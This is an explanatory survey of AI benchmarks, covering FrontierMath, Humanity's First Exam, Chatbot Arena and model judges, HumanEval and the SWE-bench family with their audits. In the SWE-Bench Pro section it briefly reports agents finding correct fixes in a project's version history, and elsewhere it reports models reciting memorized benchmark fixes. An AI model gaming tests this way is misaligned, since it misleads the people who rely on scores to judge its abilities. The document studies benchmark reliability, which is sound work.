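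When Humanity's Last Exam was released, models scored low and were overconfident in their wrong answers. The strongest models' scores are now hard to interpret. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on an Italian technology site, notes that Astra came last on the exam in OpenAI's own tables, which also showed it nearly perfect on research mathematics. Astra may lack some of the obscure knowledge that the exam requires. But about a sixth or more of the exam's answers in several subjects are doubtful, so a lower score may also mean that a model agrees with fewer of the mistakes in the answer key.

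### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with about 300 unpublished problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to early doctoral research. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. A model can run code while it works on a problem. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a second program checks the answer. The leading models scored below 2%.

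In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems, to FrontierMath. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

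| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | revised |

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath after OpenAI found more errors in it than expected. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for mistakes, and mathematicians then reviewed the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Although experts had written and checked the problems, the error rate was far higher than MMLU's, presumably because so few people can check a research-level answer.

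The errors also distort the scores in the table. If nobody could have matched the reference answers to the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was only about 62%, so part of the jump from 38% to 83% came from repairing the test. The final score of 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, doesn't depend on this argument.

OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, which created a risk of contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

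A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model has solved a problem properly. Models had solved three Tier 4 problems by the tier's launch, but all three solutions relied on true assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

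### Problems nobody has solved

After Tier 4, Epoch AI could hardly find harder problems with known answers. In January 2026 it started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. This approach works for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody had found one, but a short program can check a proposed solution by comparing every pair of rows.

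Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI in August 2026, after three people working with Anthropic's Claude found a solution. Leaked answers are not a concern when a problem is new. Developers can also safely train a model to satisfy a sound checking program, because in this case any matrix that passes the check is a Hadamard matrix. Training on COMET, by contrast, could raise a translation system's score without improving its translations.

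Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. It also removed the first problem that AI had solved, a conjecture published in 2019, after deciding that the problem wasn't notable enough.

Deciding who deserved credit was even harder. When a team used AI to solve a famous problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human. A month later it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

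*FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, avoids this difficulty by having every model work alone. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 important ones that were still unsolved. A model has 72 hours and $300 of computing to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first results GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, but the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

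These scores understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model could find a proof and still reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

Unsolved problems can also run out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Once those proofs enter training data, Epoch AI will have to compare newer models on the remaining problems.

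### Giving up part of the recipe

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published that May, Greg Burnham argued that the recipe behind tests like GPQA was obsolete. Such tests use only text, take an expert a few hours at most, have answers that are easy to grade, and consist of questions on which experts beat AI. Burnham thought that a designer could still make a useful benchmark by giving up any one of these features, though it would take more time and money:

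- **Text only.** Burnham's colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best scored around 40%, while people seem able to finish in well under half an hour.
- **Short tasks.** A model could play a long series of card games, or write a C compiler as good as the ones programmers use.
- **Easy grading.** Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Law reviews and short-story contests could judge AI work in a similar way.
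- **Experts ahead.** Designers can use unsolved problems, or tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program run faster.

These features also made the old benchmarks more reliable. Easy grading avoided the disagreements between raters that troubled translation research. Short tasks let designers include hundreds of questions, which reduced the effect of chance on the rankings. Experts' lead over the models helped them write correct reference answers, and FrontierMath's error rate suggests that they have trouble doing so without it.

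Burnham was less interested in simple questions that models get wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Burnham thought these slips were becoming rarer and that a model would often catch them during a larger task.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do, while people who rely on it need to know how often it fails. Some questions ask a model to count the mugs in a picture, for example, or to follow a simple rule for rearranging letters. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

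Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, and if at least three of four people could solve it without tools. They then ran 18 mostly newer models six times on every question. If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

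where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this figure for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The measure is severe. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its consistency score for that family is 5/15, or 33%.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
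| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on consistency. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that much of this drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 tries. But not all the mistakes were random. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

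Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which supports Burnham's view that designers can still use images to find weaknesses. Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency on vision questions only from 67% to 70%, compared with 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions. The results don't settle whether such errors matter in practice, because the models answered every question in a single exchange, without tools or a larger task in which they could notice an error.

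The questions are also harder for people than the benchmark's name suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the best models scored higher on the whole set. If a person with that accuracy made mistakes independently, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably aren't independent, but nobody took the test 16 times, so the consistency scores have no human baseline.

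## Chatbots: human preference votes and model judges

Unlike exam questions, many requests to chatbots, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii or explaining inflation to a five-year-old, don't have answers that somebody can check.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argued that neither of the usual methods could score such requests. Two good posts about Hawaii may hardly share a phrase, so metrics like BLEU are little help. Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows, but not how well it explains things or follows instructions. The team gave an MMLU question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds to Meta's LLaMA-13B and to Vicuna-13B, a version they had fine-tuned for conversation. Both models answered that the money supply would increase, so MMLU would have given them the same credit. But when asked for three examples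 of how this affects daily life, LLaMA listed "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while Vicuna discussed interest rates, inflation and employment.

### Chatbot Arena

The same group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, had opened a free website called Chatbot Arena in April 2023. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that thousands of strangers would never apply the same marking scheme, but anyone can choose between two answers. Because visitors write their own questions, there is also no fixed test set to leak. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

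To turn votes into a ranking, the Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This takes account of the opposition, so a win over a strong model raises a rating more than a win over a weak one, and two models that have never met can be compared through opponents they share. The Arena publishes the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

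P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 22nd with 1480. With a 27-point lead, Claude should win 1/(1 + 10^(−27/400)), or 54%, of the votes that choose a winner. Somebody who used both models for an afternoon might not notice the difference. The second-placed model was 2 points behind Claude, and the margins of error were 5 and 4 points, so the order of the top two was not meaningful.

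To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers blind, spending three to five minutes on each pair and looking up the facts. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Such mistakes make models look closer in quality than they are. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on the Arena's scale. The students preferred it about 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 points.

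Ratings also depend on what visitors ask. When a model judge compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on samples of 30 requests, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A site whose visitors mostly wanted film recommendations would give the two models similar ratings.

### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

A developer can't wait for thousands of votes after every change to a model, so researchers also used language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In AlpacaEval, a model responds to 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model and estimates the probability that the tested model's response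 is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Zheng and colleagues tested judges for several biases. To test for position bias, they showed a judge two similar answers, then swapped their order. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer without adding information.

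| Judge | Same verdict after swapping | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |

Position bias is easy to correct by running the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. The evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher, but both also gave some other models higher win rates than people did.

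Judges could also get facts wrong. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve on its own. When given a reference solution, it did so in only 3. In the example about bonds, GPT-4 praised Vicuna's answer as accurate, although Vicuna had written that the Federal Reserve's purchases might raise mortgage rates, when such purchases normally lower them.

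### Length control

AlpacaEval's length bias was large enough to exploit. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the instructions given to the baseline model, which by definition scores 50% against itself. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's past verdicts:

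P(m preferred to b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term is the difference in quality between the model m and the baseline b. In the second, d is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from extra length. The third term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. Once the formula is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the resulting probabilities are averaged over all 805 instructions.

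After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap isn't necessarily bias, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. Dubois and colleagues also limited how much of a result the formula could attribute to length. Without that limit, a developer might have cheated by cutting a model's wrong answers short, so that the formula attributed those losses to length.

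The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that the Arena's votes probably had their own biases.

### Style control

LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, had been hearing complaints that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Anthropic's Claude models too low. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) added each answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their total, because 20 extra words matter more in an answer of 40 words than in one of 520.

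Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. Some models' ranks changed a great deal:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

LMSYS warned that the correction relies on correlations. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better, and some of that improvement may be wrongly attributed to length. The corrected ranking therefore can't be taken as the true one, but the changes were large enough to show that presentation had shifted models by many places.

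### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the Arena listed an "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, which Meta had customised to appeal to voters. It differed from the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the Arena's team said that Meta should have made this clearer. The team published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its rules.

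Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in the month before the release. The study drew on records of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose own models competed on the Arena.

Their main objection was that a company could test many variants and publish only the best score. This inflates the published score even if all the variants are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the better of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

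Singh and colleagues tried it with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

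The Arena's team, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. They estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. They also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points each, overlapped.

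LMArena's estimate is reasonable when a variant leads only by luck, because new votes will erase that lead. But real variants differ, and if voters like one best because of its tone, it will stay ahead no matter how many more people vote. The Decoder quotes the LMArena team as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise for people's preferences. That is a fair defence of the Arena as a measure of what its visitors like, but developers and journalists had been citing it as a ranking of the most capable models.

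LMArena also answered the paper's other points:

| Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|
| Only a few favoured companies knew that they could test many variants, under an unstated policy. | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could use it. Cohere had tested nine models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. |
| OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of the data, and fully open-source models 8.9%. | The best models appear more often because visitors prefer them. Counting all models with downloadable weights, open models' share was 40.9%. |
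| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a model judge, so this doesn't show a gain on the Arena. |
| The Arena had in effect retired 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. | It would mark retired models clearly. |

The dispute about open models is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' figures for fully open-source and other downloadable models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. They also noted that ArenaHard scores had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, and translation researchers found a similar problem with learned metrics. In the experiment, Arena data helped with Arena-like questions scored by a model but did little for the other tasks tested.

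### What votes can measure

The best evidence on what the votes measure is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions didn't change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner didn't change.

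The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the difficulty and subject of the requests, so harder questions don't fully explain it. It also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so newcomers with higher standards can't be the whole explanation either. People had apparently got used to better AI. Over the whole site, "both are bad" rose from 19.4% of votes at the start to 20.6% at the end, even though the average model at the end would be expected to score about 78% against the average model at the start.

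Votes are therefore a good measure of which of two models people prefer, but they are weak evidence that either is good enough. They can't show whether an answer is true unless the voter knows or checks. Chiang and colleagues also cautioned that the Arena's visitors were probably mostly enthusiasts and researchers, and that the Arena measured helpfulness, not safety.

### The Arena in 2026

The format has spread to specialised sites. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, where programmers compare code completions in their own editors, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature. *DSArena* itself applies blind votes to entire data analyses.

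The original site is now a company called Arena. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 this was bringing in $100 million a year (Constantin 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Its customers include companies whose models it ranks. Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the process.

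Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and updated in April 2026, meet some of Singh and colleagues' demands. Arena publishes a list of retired models. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. If a company tested a model anonymously first, its score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. But Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, such as to three. Arena still lets companies test as many variants as it has room for and see the results privately, so they can choose the one that voters like best.

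Arena has also kept finding biases in the votes. It now turns some chats with one model into battles partway through, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, much as Zheng's model judges favoured the first answer. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases as it had for style, by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula.

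In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by what happens while they work, such as whether users download the files a model makes. These measures also needed fixing. One measured how quickly a model recovered after a command failed, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. In October Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and a language model now judges what counts as a failure.

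## Coding: HumanEval, SWE-bench and its revisions

Coding tasks, like writing tasks, can have many acceptable answers. But a computer can run a program and check what it does, so researchers have mostly measured coding ability with automatic tests instead of votes or model judges.

### HumanEval

Researchers at first often scored generated programs as if they were translations, by how closely the text matched a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that many different programs do the same job. A program can also match the reference almost exactly and still fail, since changing one plus sign to a minus sign can make every result wrong. When Chen and colleagues used BLEU, a translation metric, to score programs by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

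They proposed running unit tests instead. A unit test runs a piece of code on a given input and checks the output, which is how programmers already check each other's work. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem is to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. The team wrote the problems by hand because the public code in Codex's training data contained solutions to many well-known programming puzzles.

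The metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Making only k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so the team generated n = 200 for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this formula over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 out of 10 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

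Codex scored 28.8% on pass@1 and 70.2% on pass@100, while GPT-3 solved none of the problems. The higher figure overstates how well Codex would do in practice, because only someone who already has the tests can pick out the one working attempt in a hundred. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, a programmer who wants a single suggestion from an autocomplete tool doesn't have those tests.

HumanEval's tests also accepted some incorrect programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the same problems, which reduced models' pass@1 by up to 19.3% and their pass@100 by up to 28.9%. More tests could fix that fault, but most of the problems still needed only a few lines of code. By mid-2024 the leading models solved about 90% of HumanEval's problems.

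### SWE-bench

Programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, made a benchmark of this work from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an "issue". Somebody responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks in three steps:

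1. Collect about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. Keep those that the maintainers merged, that resolve an issue, and that also add or change tests.
3. Restore the project to its state before the change, then run the new tests with and without the fix. Keep the task if at least one test fails without the fix and passes with it.

This left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the text of the issue and the old code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. It doesn't see the tests, which come in two sets. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

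The best-scoring model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It saw only the files that a keyword search chose, and it couldn't look around the project or run code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the developers had changed, it resolved 4.8%. Scores rose quickly once researchers tested agents, which can open files, run programs and correct their own mistakes.

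Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests was not enough, because models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's. A working fix could also fail the tests, because developers write tests for a pull request to check one particular fix. The team tried to remove the worst cases by excluding tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess the function's name.

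### SWE-bench Verified

Many unfair tasks got past this filter, so OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 random tasks, with three people reading each one. They looked for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject correct fixes. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2%, about twice what the same agent program had scored on the original benchmark. Removing unfair tasks probably explains part of the increase, but tasks with clear descriptions may also be easier. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

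Companies began routinely reporting Verified scores when they announced new models. By July 2025, according to the SWE-bench website, a 100-line agent program could score 65%. Progress then slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

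The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

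One of the faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that the tool ignored type hints, which are labels showing what kind of data a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. Suppose a model solves this by writing a function called `read_hint`, and the diagrams come out right. The developer who fixed the original bug had called a similar function `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function with that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. Python can't find the function, so it stops with an error before checking any diagrams, and the model gets no credit. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks with this fault but missed this one, as did the reviewers in 2024.

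Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. If no system could solve those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best systems were already close to that.

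But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly specified in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the idea that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the information itself. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited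 a fix when given only the task's ID.

These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. Because of the faulty tests, a model that remembers the original fix for a task like Pylint's will beat one that can only work out a good fix for itself. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

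### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had designed their benchmark at Scale AI to avoid both contamination and easy tasks. They noted that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks needed changes to only one or two lines. In Pro, the developers' own fixes average 107 lines across four files. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | Access |
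|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for detecting overfitting later |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' private code | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the legal risk to deter AI companies from training on such code, though the licences don't technically prevent it. OpenAI's contamination test found some signs that models had been trained on Pro's tasks, but far fewer than for Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

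To make the tests fair, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where necessary, they also listed the function names that the tests expect, which would have solved the problem with the Pylint task. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but the additions also give a model more information about what to build, which could make the task easier.

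GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public set in the main results, without a spending limit, and 15.7% on the commercial set. Deng and colleagues conclude that commercial code is harder to work with, but contamination of the public code would also make the public score higher than the commercial one.

OpenAI reports that scores on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the rise. It matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% without it, so removing the limit alone added about 16 points.

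The environment that Scale AI supplied also let agents find the correct fix in the project's version history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, says that the model's developers changed the official set-up to prevent this.

### The second audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's public set. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

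In one review, agents based on Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell whether a programmer could infer an unstated requirement from the project's conventions. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. This review flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set.

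In the other review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

Strict tests and missing requirements appeared again, along with descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The February audit was unlikely to find such tests because it covered only tasks that a model often failed.

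Models therefore must have received some undeserved credit on Pro. They passed 80.3% of the tasks, although only 72.6% were sound even by the agents' lower count of flawed tasks. Lax tests account for about four points of the difference. On the remaining tasks, models presumably guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the results of its audits, because it sells models that customers compare by their scores on these benchmarks, and it benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the second audit the same week it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigating agents were also OpenAI products. However, the engineers found more faults than the agents did, and the first audit exposed contamination in OpenAI's own model.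 Anyone can also download the tasks and check the examples.

Deng and colleagues defended their benchmark's quality in the original paper, noting that engineers had built each environment by hand and reviewers had removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. They also listed the benchmark's main weakness, its dependence on tests, as a limitation, because a correct solution can fail the tests written for the original one. They proposed adding written criteria and human judgements of code quality. The audit suggests that they were right about the weakness but overestimated how much their reviewers had reduced it.

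### Patches that maintainers would merge

Even perfect tests would show only that a patch works. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

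The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, faults the tests should have caught. Accounting for the difference reduced METR's estimate of the length of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time, from about 50 minutes of a person's work to about 8.

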